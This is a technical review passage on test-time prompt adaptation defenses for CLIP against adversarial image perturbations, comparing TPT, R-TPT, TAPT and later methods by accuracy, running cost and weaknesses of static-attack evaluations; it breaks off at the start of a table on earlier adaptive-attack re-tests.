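Test-time prompt adaptation makes altered copies of the test image and uses them to adjust the prompt before the model answers. Randomized smoothing, another defense, also makes many altered copies of an image, but it only runs the classifier on them. Test-time prompt adaptation needs no labeled images from the user's task and works with any class names.

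R-TPT and TAPT, both presented at CVPR 2025, defend against adversarial attacks by adapting the prompt to each test image. They build on TPT, an earlier method for improving clean accuracy.

### TPT: learning from one unlabeled image

Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, had to find a training loss that works without a label. They used entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is:

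$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. With two classes and natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 to 0.693.

TPT works like this:

1. Make 63 random crops of the test image and resize them to full size. With the original, that gives 64 views.
2. Classify every view with the prompt "a photo of a [CLASS]" and compute the entropy of each prediction.
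3. Keep the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, which is about six.
4. Average the predicted probabilities of these views and compute the entropy of the average.
5. Take one gradient step on the prompt's four context vectors to lower that entropy.
6. Classify the original image with the new prompt, and go back to the old prompt for the next image.

The crops therefore influence the answer only through the prompt. Step 3, which Shu and colleagues call confidence selection, exists because a random crop can miss the object. On ImageNet and four variants, a ResNet50 version of CLIP averaged 44.2% accuracy without TPT, 45.9% with TPT but no selection, and 47.3% with both.

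The gains on the larger ViT-B/16 were similar. Average accuracy rose from 57.2% to 60.8% on the four ImageNet variants and from 63.6% to 65.1% on ten other datasets. The largest gain, 6.9 points, was on ImageNet-A. This dataset consists of unaltered photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies, so the gain does not measure robustness to attacks, even though the photographs are called "natural adversarial examples".

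### Why a wrong view can look confident

Entropy measures how certain a prediction is, not which class it favors. A view that gives "dog" 99% has the same entropy as one that gives "cat" 99%. This is harmless as long as confident views tend to be right, but under attack, high confidence no longer indicates a correct prediction.

PGD keeps increasing the loss after the model misclassifies the image, so the wrong class often ends up with nearly all the probability. The attacked image is one of the 64 views, and its prediction has such low entropy that it will probably be among the six that TPT keeps. Cropping and resizing disrupt the perturbation, so many of the other views may lean toward the right class again. But the prediction is likely to be uncertain for a view in which the attack is only partly disrupted, and confidence selection discards such views.

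Entropy is a weak criterion for selecting views even without an attack. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, studied clean images that the averaged prediction gets wrong but at least one view gets right. These made up 49% to 73% of all errors, depending on the dataset and encoder. On such images, entropy ranked a correct view ahead of an incorrect one 50.3% of the time, about chance, compared with 78.8% over all images. Selecting views by entropy gave the right answer on 20.2% of them, against 17.2% for random selection. Selection using the true label reached 84.0%, so the views contained far more useful information than entropy selection used.

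TPT offers almost no protection. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, tested it with ViT-B/16 at a budget of 4/255, and its robust accuracy was 0.0% on seven of their eight datasets, the same as for CLIP without TPT. (The eighth dataset has a problem discussed below.)

### Splitting the entropy in two

R-TPT (robust test-time prompt tuning) changes TPT's loss. The change comes from an identity for the entropy of an average. Let $p^1, \dots, p^n$ be the predictions for the selected views and $\bar p$ their mean. Then

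$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n} H(p^b) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^b, \bar p)$$

The entropy of the average prediction equals the average entropy of the views' predictions plus their average KL divergence from the average prediction. This follows from writing $H(\bar p)$ as the average over views of $-\sum_c p^b_c \log \bar p_c$ and replacing $\log \bar p_c$ with $\log p^b_c - \log (p^b_c/\bar p_c)$.

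Suppose two views have predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693. Each view has an entropy of 0.325 and diverges from the mean by 0.368, which add up to 0.693. Both views are fairly certain, so just over half of the entropy of the mean comes from their disagreement.

TPT can lower the sum by making the views' predictions more certain or by bringing them closer to their average. Shu and colleagues describe the aim as consistent predictions across views, but a single step may not achieve this. Sukumar and Thayasiyam give an example in which the loss falls while one view moves further from the average. This can happen because the sum still falls if the average entropy drops by more than the divergence rises.

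For an attacked image, Sheng and colleagues see the divergence as the harmful part, because the attacked original distorts the mean. Suppose TPT has kept three views of a cat picture. The attacked original gives "dog" 99.9%, and two crops each give "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%. Although two of the three views favor "cat", the mean gives "dog" 60% because the attacked original's probability for "dog" is so high.

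The gradients show what happens next. Let $p_b$ be the probability of "dog" in view $b$ and $\bar p$ its mean over the views. With two classes, a gradient step pushes the view's score gap toward "dog" in proportion to

$$p_b(1-p_b)\log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p} \;\;\text{(entropy of the average)} \qquad p_b(1-p_b)\log\frac{p_b}{1-p_b} \;\;\text{(average entropy)}$$

For each of the two crops, TPT's loss gives a push of +0.097, toward the wrong class, while the average entropy alone gives a push of −0.097, toward "cat". The attacked image contributes only +0.007 to the average entropy's push, because its prediction is so close to certain that the factor $p_b(1-p_b)$ is nearly zero.

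R-TPT therefore drops the divergence and minimizes only the average entropy:

$$L_{\mathrm{point}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B} H(p^b)$$

where $B$ is the set of selected views. On clean images this should change little, since confident views of a clean image mostly agree and the divergence is small anyway.

The new loss makes the prediction for each view more confident whether or not it is correct, though, so it helps only if cropping has mostly undone the attack. Sheng and colleagues also never compare the two losses with everything else held fixed. Their ablation has a row for the prompt update alone, but its scores are identical to TPT's, so it appears to use TPT's loss. We therefore don't know how much robustness comes from dropping the divergence.

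### Weighting views by their neighbors

A better prompt is rarely enough to correct the classification of an attacked image. R-TPT tunes only the text, so the attacked image's embedding doesn't change, and one gradient step moves the class vectors only slightly. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this and use all the views of the image to make the final prediction.

They weight each view by its reliability, the average cosine similarity between its image embedding and those of its $K$ nearest neighbors among the other views:

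$$r_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k \in N_i} \cos(f_i, f_k)$$

R-TPT applies a softmax to the reliabilities to get the weights, then outputs the weighted average of the predictions. A view that misses the object tends to have an embedding far from the others, so it gets a low weight. The attacked original also gets a low weight if cropping has removed the perturbation's effect from the other views, because the attack has moved its embedding away from theirs. Sheng and colleagues report a weight close to zero for an attacked original and a high weight for an unaltered one.

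The paper doesn't specify the softmax temperature, which affects how strongly the weights differ. With a temperature of 1, reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 would give weights that differ by a factor of only 1.35. Penalizing outliers substantially would require a small temperature, like the one CLIP applies to its similarity scores. The number of neighbors seems to matter little, since results on a texture dataset were stable for $K$ from 10 to 30.

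### What R-TPT achieves

Sheng and colleagues tested R-TPT on eight datasets, but the following averages leave out the aircraft dataset. Every method has exactly the same accuracy on it with and without the attack, including undefended CLIP at 23.9%, so the attack was evidently never applied to those images. The averages are for standard CLIP with ViT-B/16, under 100 rounds of PGD at 4/255.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
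| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, hand-written prompt | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| TPT | 67.8% | 0.0% |
| MTA | 67.7% | 30.7% |
| Plain average over all views | 63.4% | 35.2% |
| R-TPT | 66.4% | 43.7% |

(With aircraft included, the published averages for R-TPT are 61.1% and 41.2%.)

*On the Test-Time Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella and Ayed, 2024) introduces MTA, which tunes no prompt. MTA looks for the densest region among the views' embeddings and scores each view by how well it fits there. Zanella and Ayed designed it for clean accuracy, so its 30.7% accuracy under attack is a by-product. A plain average is more accurate under attack but loses over three points of clean accuracy. R-TPT is 8.5 points more robust than the plain average and loses almost no clean accuracy.

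Satellite images are the exception. R-TPT has 8.5% robust accuracy on them and lowers clean accuracy from 42.2% to 34.7%. The plain average does even worse, with 2.2% robust and 28.2% clean accuracy, so the augmentations seem to be the problem.

R-TPT also works with other encoders. On the larger ViT-L/14, its average robust accuracy excluding aircraft is 54.3% at the same budget, compared with 46.7% for the plain average. With a ResNet50, it scores 47.7% on ImageNet, up from 0.1% for undefended CLIP, though under a much milder attack with a budget of 1/255 and seven PGD steps.

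### TAPT: starting from a robust prompt

TAPT (test-time adversarial prompt tuning) differs from R-TPT in three ways. It starts from prompts that have already gone through adversarial tuning, it adapts visual tokens as well as text, and it compares the views' features with statistics stored in advance. Wang and colleagues prepare the following before deployment:

1. Tune one set of prompts on attacked ImageNet images, as in the fixed-prompt methods, and another set on clean ones.
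2. Run ImageNet through the encoder with each set. For every layer, store the mean and variance of the embeddings.

For each test image, TAPT then does this:

1. Make 63 randomly cropped and flipped copies, and keep the 10% of the 64 views with the lowest entropy.
2. Compute the entropy of their averaged prediction, exactly as TPT does.
3. Compute the mean and variance of the kept views' embeddings at every layer, and measure how far these are from the stored values.
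4. Take one gradient step on the prompts to lower the combined loss.
5. Classify the image with the updated prompts, then reset them to the robust starting point.

For layer $\ell$ of $N$, let $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma^2_\ell$ be the mean and variance over the kept views. The distance from the adversarial statistics is

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N} \Big( \|\mu_\ell - \mu_{\mathrm{adv},\ell}\|_1 + \|\sigma^2_\ell - \sigma^2_{\mathrm{adv},\ell}\|_1 \Big)$$

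The distance $L_{\mathrm{clean}}$ has the same form, and the full loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{TAPT}} = L_{\mathrm{entropy}} + \alpha L_{\mathrm{adv}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\mathrm{clean}}$$

The term "adversarial" statistics can mislead, because Wang and colleagues describe them as the statistics of ImageNet under the adversarially tuned prompts and don't mention attacking the images first. The loss thus pulls a test image's features toward those of ordinary images under a robust prompt.

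Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and present it as a balance between robustness and clean accuracy, but because the alignment loss uses absolute distances, this setting only corrects features that fall outside the interval between the clean and adversarial means. Suppose one stored mean is 1 and the other is 3. The loss for this feature is then 1 whether the test image's value is 1, 2 or 3, and it rises only outside that range. Any larger $\alpha$ moves the minimum to the adversarial mean, and any smaller one moves it to the clean mean.

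The variance is also an odd target, because six crops of one photograph will vary much less than photographs of a thousand classes, with or without an attack. Comparing the means is probably more useful, but Wang and colleagues don't test the two separately.

### What TAPT achieves

The main comparison is between TAPT and the same prompts left fixed after tuning on ImageNet. These are average robust accuracies over 11 datasets, under AutoAttack at 1/255:

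| Prompt design | ViT-B/16, fixed | ViT-B/16, TAPT | ViT-B/32, fixed | ViT-B/32, TAPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual tokens only | 16.3% | 48.9% | 10.5% | 44.6% |
| Linked visual and text tokens | 15.6% | 41.5% | 11.1% | 42.5% |
| Independent visual and text tokens | 17.2% | 53.8% | 11.0% | 49.0% |

Every design gains at least 25 points. Clean accuracy also rises, by an average of 10.4 points for independent tokens on ViT-B/16. Part of this gain comes from satellite images, where TAPT raises accuracy from 17.2% with fixed prompts to 48.3%.

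TAPT's experiments use a quarter of the perturbation budget in R-TPT's ViT experiments, and the attacks and datasets also differ, so comparing 53.8% with 43.7% can't show which method is more robust.

Wang and colleagues separated the parts of the loss on ImageNet:

| Loss used at test time | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (fixed prompts) | 21.2% |
| Alignment only | 28.7% |
| Entropy only | 38.3% |
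| Both | 48.2% |

Entropy alone adds 17 points and alignment alone adds 7.6. Together they add 27, slightly more than the sum, so neither makes the other redundant. But the tuned prompts and the stored statistics also came from ImageNet. Alignment could be less useful for satellite images or textures, whose features differ from ImageNet's for reasons unrelated to an attack.

Carrying the prompt over from one image to the next for up to 32 images before resetting it raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 49.9% to 51.6%, but lowered the average over the ten other datasets from 47.9% to 44.5%. Without any reset, accuracy fell to 0.5% on ImageNet and 3.8% on the other datasets. The likely cause is a known weakness of entropy as a loss. A prompt that gives every image the same class with full confidence has zero entropy, and many unsupervised steps in a row can produce such a prompt. Wang and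 colleagues recommend resetting after every image because an attacker could otherwise use one image to corrupt the prompt for later ones.

### The attacks came before the defense

The headline scores in both papers are all for static attacks, in which the attacker finishes the perturbation before the defense makes its views or changes the prompt.

Sheng and colleagues openly state that they compute the attack on CLIP before adaptation. They argue that this is realistic because attackers have the open-source model but don't know what algorithm the victim runs. That may be true of a casual attacker, but R-TPT's code is also public.

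In Wang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker knows the model but perturbs the images "prior to inference". According to their code page, users generate the attacked images beforehand with the separate program for fixed prompts. The supplement also reports 46.3% accuracy under an adaptive attack.

R-TPT's tables show how mild a static attack can be. Sheng and colleagues tested a ViT-B/32 backbone trained for robustness with TeCoA. Excluding the aircraft dataset, its accuracy averaged 37.3% on clean images and 14.0% under a 4/255 attack computed on that encoder. In another table, where the attack apparently targeted standard CLIP, it averaged 35.9%. Those perturbations had little effect because they were computed on a different model. A test-time defense also changes the model, so it can weaken a static attack in the same way.

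TAPT's results are a reason for similar caution. On Caltech101, a dataset of common objects, with independent tokens on ViT-B/16, the fixed prompts score 65.3% under PGD and 57.1% under AutoAttack, while TAPT scores 79.0% and 80.3%. AutoAttack is the stronger attack against the fixed prompts, but not after TAPT updates them.

TAPT takes one step with a learning rate of 0.0005, and the first step of its optimizer changes each learned number by roughly that amount. If such a small change more than doubles robust accuracy, many of the perturbations probably worked only for the exact prompt they were made for.

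### Views or prompt update?

Both methods make random views and update a prompt, but only R-TPT's ablation separates the effects of these two steps. It uses a ResNet50 with an attack budget of 1/255. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, and the first column of results averages all eight datasets, including aircraft.

| What the defense does | Eight datasets | ImageNet and four variants |
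| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 53.2% / 2.4% | 44.2% / 0.3% |
| Updates the prompt | 55.2% / 3.6% | 47.2% / 0.7% |
| Averages the views | 50.6% / 41.3% | 42.7% / 29.5% |
| Averages the views and updates the prompt | 53.3% / 44.3% | 46.7% / 34.2% |
| Averages the views by reliability | 51.6% / 44.3% | 44.8% / 33.4% |
| Averages by reliability and updates the prompt (R-TPT) | 53.7% / 45.8% | 47.1% / 35.4% |

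An unweighted average of predictions over randomly augmented views, with the original prompt, provides about 90% of R-TPT's robustness gain on the eight datasets and 83% on the ImageNet group. Once the views are weighted by reliability, updating the prompt adds 1.5 and 2.0 points of robustness, respectively. It adds slightly more clean accuracy, 2.1 and 2.3 points, which offsets the loss from averaging. R-TPT's robustness therefore comes mainly from random augmentation, and its prompt tuning mostly restores clean accuracy.

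As with APT, updating the prompt helps more on a robust encoder, whose embeddings move less under attack. With the TeCoA encoder at 4/255, TPT alone raised average robust accuracy from 14.0% to 18.6%, again excluding aircraft. A plain average of the views reached 22.0%, and R-TPT reached 23.9%.

Experiments on clean images also suggest that the views matter more than the prompt update. Sukumar and Thayasiyam varied each stage of the procedure separately on ImageNet-A. Selecting the confident views accounted for 18.9 points of accuracy and the averaging method for 2.1, while the gradient step lowered accuracy by 0.03 points. The gradient step has so little effect partly because confidence selection keeps near-certain views, which contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

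This doesn't contradict TPT's 6.9-point gain on the same dataset. TPT classifies only the original image, so the crops can affect its prediction only through the prompt update. A method that averages the selected views uses their information directly, without changing the prompt. Farina, Franchi and colleagues (2024) turned this approach into ZERO in *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*. They report that on clean images it matches or clearly beats the best methods of the time.

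TAPT is harder to judge. It has no final vote among the views, so its gain over fixed prompts must come from updating the prompt. Unlike TPT and R-TPT, it also changes visual tokens, which can move the attacked image's embedding. But Wang and colleagues left out the obvious control of keeping the ImageNet-tuned prompts fixed and averaging their predictions over the same views. If that came close to 48% on ImageNet, TAPT's update would be unnecessary for robustness, as R-TPT's nearly is.

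## Later test-time methods and their running cost

R-TPT and TAPT are slow because they process many views and update a prompt for every test image. The methods that followed in 2026 mostly keep this design but change how they make, weight or compare the views.

### Where the time goes

Undefended CLIP needs one forward pass through the image encoder per image, since it can compute the class vectors in advance. R-TPT needs 64, one per view. It also changes the text prompt, so the text encoder has to process every class description, backpropagate a gradient to the prompt, and process every description again. With ImageNet's thousand classes, this takes about 2,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes through the text encoder per image. The gradient never enters the image encoder, because the prompt affects only the class vectors.

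TAPT also adapts visual tokens, so it has to backpropagate through the image encoder for the about six views it keeps. It then runs one more forward pass on the original image with the updated tokens.

Measured times vary widely. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports 3.37 milliseconds per image for undefended CLIP and 176 for R-TPT, about 52 times as long. At those speeds, a million images take 56 minutes without the defense and 49 hours with it. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two figures to the hundredth of a millisecond, so both papers' figures probably come from a single measurement.

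Kim and Um (2026), in *SS-TPT*, found that R-TPT took only about four times as long as undefended CLIP. On an A100 with a ResNet50 encoder, R-TPT took 1.67 seconds per image and undefended CLIP took 0.43. One pass through this small encoder should take milliseconds, so most of the 0.43 seconds is probably fixed overhead, such as loading the image, which lowers the ratio. A plain average over the same number of views took 1.38 seconds. Processing the views therefore accounts for about three quarters of the time R-TPT adds, and the prompt update and reliability weights account for the rest.

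Kim and Um report that TAPT used 3.6 GB of memory with 16 views, compared with 2.4 GB for R-TPT and 0.9 GB for undefended CLIP. They label all these figures as ResNet50 but say elsewhere that they could run TAPT only on ViT-B/16, so the TAPT figure may come from a different encoder. The nearest available timing is for TAPT's successor, TAME, which adds 0.105 to 0.172 seconds per image on an H200.

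### SS-TPT: fewer views, weighted more sharply

Using fewer views saves time but makes R-TPT less robust. On Caltech101, going from 64 views to 16 lowered its robust accuracy from 79.8% to 69.3%. Kim and Um argue that this happens because one bad view does more harm when there are few others to offset it.

SS-TPT scores each view in two ways. Stability measures how little the prediction changes after a weak random alteration, such as a rotation of up to five degrees or a slight blur. Suitability measures how close the view's embedding lies to those of the other views, much like R-TPT's reliability. Let $p_i$ be the prediction for view $i$, $\tilde p_i$ the prediction after the weak alteration, and $f_i$ the view's embedding, scaled to length 1. Then

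$$S^{\mathrm{stab}}_i = \frac{1}{D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p_i, \tilde p_i) + \eta} \qquad S^{\mathrm{suit}}_i = \frac{1}{\mathrm{mean}_{j \ne i}\,\|f_i - f_j\|^2 + \eta}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence, and $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. SS-TPT rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1, combines them with 60% of the weight on stability, and applies a softmax with a temperature of 0.25. A view with a combined score of 1 then counts about 55 times as much as a view with a score of 0.

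These weights determine the final vote and also enter the loss for the prompt update:

$$L = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B} \Big[H(p_i) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i,\, \hat p_{-i})\Big]$$

Here $B$ is the set of the three most confident views, and $\hat p_{-i}$ is the weighted average prediction of the views other than $i$. Kim and Um restore the divergence term that R-TPT dropped, but use a weighted average in which the attacked original should have little weight. In the earlier example, the predicted probability of "dog" was 99.9% for the attacked original and 40% for each of two crops. For either crop, the unweighted average of the other two views is 70%. If the original scores 0 and the crops score 1, the weighted average is 41%.

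SS-TPT averages 46.8% robust accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 40.4% for R-TPT, when every method uses 16 views. These results are for ResNet50 under seven rounds of PGD at 1/255. Most of the gain comes from using the new weights in the vote. Accuracy is 40.8% without the weights, 42.0% with them only in the loss, and 45.5% with them only in the vote.

SS-TPT's speed gain is more useful. On Caltech101, SS-TPT with 16 views takes 0.74 seconds, less than half as long as R-TPT with 64 views, and its accuracy is slightly higher at 81.0%. The time doesn't fall in proportion to the number of views because SS-TPT also needs a weakly altered copy of each view, which makes 32 passes through the image encoder. Using 64 views instead of 16 adds only 0.7 points on the eight datasets for which Kim and Um report both settings.

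### TAME: a mixture of prompts

TAME keeps TAPT's procedure but replaces its single prompt with five "expert" prompts, first tuned on ImageNet. A small network called a router reads the image's tokens and gives expert $e$ a weight $\pi_e(x)$. The prompt for the image is the weighted average of the experts:

$$\tilde P(x) = \sum_{e=1}^{5} \pi_e(x)\,P^e$$

One gradient step then updates both the experts and the router. The loss is TAPT's, plus a penalty for experts that resemble one another and a penalty for unequal weights:

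$$L_{\mathrm{bal}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{e=1}^{5}\left(\bar\pi_e - \frac{1}{5}\right)^2$$

where $\bar\pi_e$ is the expert's average weight over the kept views. In ordinary training, a penalty like this spreads a whole batch of images across the experts. Here it applies to one image at a time, so it draws every image toward the same equal mixture and works against the purpose of the router. It may have little effect in practice, because its strength rises gradually over the update steps and TAME normally takes only one.

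*TAME* reports 54.1% average robust accuracy over 11 datasets under AutoAttack at 1/255 with ViT-B/16, nearly the same as TAPT's 53.8%. Under PGD, TAME leads by more, 51.6% to 48.1%, but much of that lead comes from ImageNet, where TAME scores 61.7% and TAPT 50.0%. On the other ten datasets, TAME leads by 2.6 points under PGD and is slightly behind under AutoAttack.

TAME makes 256 views per image, four times as many as TAPT, but this doesn't seem to explain its lead on ImageNet, because with a single expert it scores 51.2% there, close to TAPT. The loss ablation suggests that the alignment loss contributes to the uneven results. On ImageNet, fixed prompts score 25.3%, while updating them gives 30.5% with the entropy loss alone and 57.6% with the alignment loss alone. As in TAPT, the alignment loss uses ImageNet statistics, which would favor ImageNet.

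The defense weakens quickly as the perturbation budget grows, with average accuracy under PGD falling to 40.6% at 2/255 and 18.3% at 4/255. Taking four update steps raises accuracy at 4/255 to 28.8% but requires more computation.

### Attention-guided prompt tuning

Random crops can remove the details that distinguish similar classes, such as the markings on a dog's face. Hai, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness*, try to protect these details:

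1. Make mildly altered copies of the image by flipping and center-cropping, and a heavily altered version of each.
2. Compute an attention map for each mild copy, which estimates how much each patch contributes to the prediction.
3. Blend each mild copy $b_i$ with its heavy version $\tilde x_i$ to get a view, $x_i = (1-\lambda)\,b_i + \lambda\,\tilde x_i$, using one value of $\lambda$ for the 20% of patches with the most attention and another for the rest.
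4. Keep the most confident views and take one gradient step to lower their average entropy, as in R-TPT.
5. Weight the predictions of the kept views in proportion to $\exp(-\mathrm{TV}(A_i))$, where $\mathrm{TV}(A_i)$ adds up the differences between neighboring patches in the view's attention map.

The last step treats a scattered attention map as a sign that the object in a view is damaged or missing. Attacks also scatter standard attention maps, so Hai and colleagues compute theirs from gradients with respect to whole tokens instead of individual attention weights.

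The published settings contradict the purpose of step 3, because $\lambda$ is 0.8 for the important patches and 0.2 for the others, which would alter the important patches most. Either the formula or the list of settings probably has the two values swapped.

With ViT-B/16 and 100 rounds of PGD at 4/255, the method averages 45.7% robust accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 39.9% for R-TPT. Its clean accuracy is 63.0%, 1.6 points above undefended CLIP. Better views and better vote weights both help. The attention maps raise robust accuracy from a baseline of 31.8% by 6.3 points when they guide only the vote, 9.8 when they guide only the blending, and 13.9 when they guide both. The lead over R-TPT shrinks to 0.4 points on a broader set of data, ImageNet and four variants, with ResNet50 at 1/255.

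Computing the maps makes the method slow, at 2.71 seconds per image with 64 views on the pets dataset. With 16 views it takes 0.53 seconds, and robust accuracy falls only from 70.5% to 69.8%.

### RITA: comparing sets of embeddings

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation*, propose RITA, which compares all the views with several class vectors at once. It uses optimal transport, a way of measuring the distance between two sets by the cheapest way of moving mass from one to the other. Each of the 64 views holds 1/64 of the mass, and each of a class's four vectors must receive a quarter. Moving mass from view embedding $f_n$ to class vector $w_k^m$ costs one minus their cosine similarity:

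$$d(x,k) = \min_T \sum_{n,m} T_{nm}\big(1-\cos(f_n, w_k^m)\big) - \lambda\,h(T)$$

$T_{nm}$ is the mass sent from view $n$ to vector $m$, and $h(T)$ is the entropy of the plan. The entropy term makes the problem quick to solve. The method predicts the class with the smallest distance.

Suppose there are two views and two vectors, each with half the mass. The first view's transport costs to the two vectors are 0.70 and 0.80, and the second view's are 0.72 and 0.74. Without the entropy term, the best plan matches the first view to the first vector and the second view to the second, for a distance of 0.72. The reverse matching would give 0.76.

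Zhu and colleagues say that this reduces the influence of outlying views. But every view must send all of its mass, so the attacked original has the same weight as any other view. With only one vector per class, only one plan would be possible, and RITA would average the views' similarities.

RITA also keeps a cache of embeddings from confident views of earlier test images, sorted by predicted class. It adds a second transport distance, from the current views to the cached ones. Its predictions therefore depend on earlier images, which an attacker may have supplied, even though the paper describes the tests as treating every image independently. The cache's benefit is uncertain. In an ablation with ViT-B/32 at 1/255, the cache raises average robust accuracy from 49.4% to 55.0%, but the main results give 49.7% for what appears to be the same complete method.

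It is unclear whether RITA adapts a prompt, because the paper's text describes one gradient step per image but the published algorithm has no such step. RITA also uses class descriptions written by a language model, which could help regardless of the transport method. It takes 1.76 seconds per image, about the same as R-TPT's 1.70 in the same test.

### Results against R-TPT

Each row below comes from the paper that introduced the new method and gives average robust accuracy under PGD on standard CLIP:

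| New method | Encoder | Budget, PGD rounds | Views | Plain average of views | R-TPT | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SS-TPT | ResNet50 | 1/255, 7 | 16 | 34.2% | 40.4% | 46.8% |
| SS-TPT | ViT-B/16 | 4/255, 100 | 16 | 20.0% | 39.1% | 41.1% |
| TAME | ViT-B/16 | 1/255, 100 | 256 | not reported | 48.9% | 51.6% |
| Attention-guided | ViT-B/16 | 4/255, 100 | 64 | 31.9% (after TPT's update) | 39.9% | 45.7% |
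| RITA | ViT-B/16 | 1/255, 7 | 64 | 51.6% | 50.5% | 52.7% |
| RITA | ViT-B/16 | 4/255, 7 | 64 | 33.8% | 33.1% | 35.0% |

The number of views listed applies to the new method. Datasets differ between papers, so only comparisons within a row are fair, and even those may use settings that favor the new method. For example, SS-TPT's lead at 4/255 was measured with 16 views, the setting it was designed for.

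A plain average beats R-TPT only in the RITA rows. The attack used for those rows also differs from the one in the R-TPT paper. TPT's accuracy under it is 21.9% at 4/255, whereas Sheng and colleagues measured 0.0% on nearly every dataset.

On a robust backbone, the choice of test-time method makes little difference. Kim and Um tested a TeCoA-trained ViT-B/32 at 4/255 and got 17.4% with a plain average, 17.5% with R-TPT and 18.1% with SS-TPT. Zhu and colleagues tested three adversarially fine-tuned encoders, and RITA beat a plain average by about one percentage point on each.

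### Defenses that leave the prompt alone

Other test-time defenses keep the prompt fixed and correct the image. TTC, for example, adds a counter-perturbation to it. *Backdoor as Probe* compares several of these defenses with R-TPT on 16 datasets, using ViT-B/16. Its method, BaP, edits one layer of the image encoder so that attacked images produce a strong signal there, then corrects only the images that produce that signal.

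The table gives average robust accuracy. The 4/255 figures combine the paper's four group averages, weighted by the number of datasets in each group. The results in the AutoAttack column come from only one of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, run for 50 steps.

| Defense | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3 ms |
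| TTC | 24.5% | 8.5% | 0.3% | 34 ms |
| Low-pass filter | 34.5% | 22.5% | 18.6% | not reported |
| R-TPT | 51.2% | 35.4% | 30.5% | 176 ms |
| BaP | 52.3% | 42.3% | 22.1% | 31 ms |

R-TPT clearly beats the older defenses. Kim and Um found the same with ViT-B/16 at 4/255, where R-TPT scored 39.1% and TTC 4.9%. TAPT scored 11.4%, but they ran it without its robust starting prompts. BaP beats R-TPT under PGD at both budgets but trails it under AutoAttack.

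BaP is much faster than R-TPT. It averages 31 milliseconds per image when half of all images are attacked, and a clean image takes 3.75 milliseconds, barely more than without a defense. R-TPT takes 176 milliseconds whether or not the image is attacked, but its clean accuracy is slightly higher, at 63.3% compared with 61.1% for BaP.

The choice of competitors also affects how good a method looks. *Backdoor as Probe* reports 34.6% for BaP on ImageNet under PGD at 4/255. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, an earlier paper, reports 60.3% for its own image-correcting method. The test appears to be the same, since both papers report the same scores for undefended CLIP and for TTC. *Backdoor as Probe* discusses the earlier method but leaves it out of the comparison.

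Kim and Um also published MAC, a defense without prompt tuning, in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026). It averages 45.2% robust accuracy over ten datasets, and with ViT-B/32 it takes 0.14 seconds per image and 0.27 GB of memory. They don't include it in SS-TPT's tables, but *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) tests both and reports clean accuracy of 66.1% for MAC, 63.3% for SS-TPT and 66.5% for undefended CLIP. Adapting the prompt is therefore not the only way to reach this level of robustness, and it rarely uses the least time or memory.

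These comparisons cannot establish which defense is safer, because they use static attacks, which do not adapt to the defense. Such attacks can be a weak test. On aircraft photographs, for example, BaP classifies 20.7% of the clean images correctly and 22.4% of the attacked ones, so the attack did not lower its accuracy.

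## Testing test-time defenses with adaptive attacks

Test-time defenses are harder to evaluate than fixed prompts because the classifier changes with the image. R-TPT and TAPT tune the prompt for each test image, using random views of that image.

A static attack looks for the perturbation that does the most harm to undefended CLIP, but the deployed system answers only after making the views and updating the prompt. Let $f$ be undefended CLIP, $F$ the whole defense and $r$ its random choices. Within the attack budget, the two kinds of attack then solve different problems:

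$$\text{static: } \max_{\delta}\, L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \qquad \text{adaptive: } \max_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(F(x+\delta,\, r),\, y)\big]$$

Suppose a static attack fools CLIP on the original image but on only 30% of random crops. A vote among the crops then gives the right answer. But another perturbation within the same budget might fool 60% of the crops, and the static attack was not optimized to find it. To find it, the attacker has to average gradients over many random crops.

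The prompt update adds another difficulty because the image affects the answer both directly, as the input to classify, and indirectly, by changing the prompt. To exploit the indirect effect, the attacker has to backpropagate through the defender's gradient step. Some operations, such as keeping the most confident 10% of views, are all-or-nothing choices with no useful gradient, so the attacker has to approximate them. A poor approximation makes the defense look stronger than it is. For reasons like these, RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, excludes randomized models and models that optimize at inference.

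### Nine earlier defenses

Researchers encountered this problem before anyone built test-time defenses for CLIP. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defenses for ordinary image classifiers. Their attacker knew the whole defense and all its parameters, but not the state of the random number generator. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The last column gives the accuracy of the same network without its test-time step.

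| What the defense does at test time | Slowdown | Originally reported | Re-tested | Network alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
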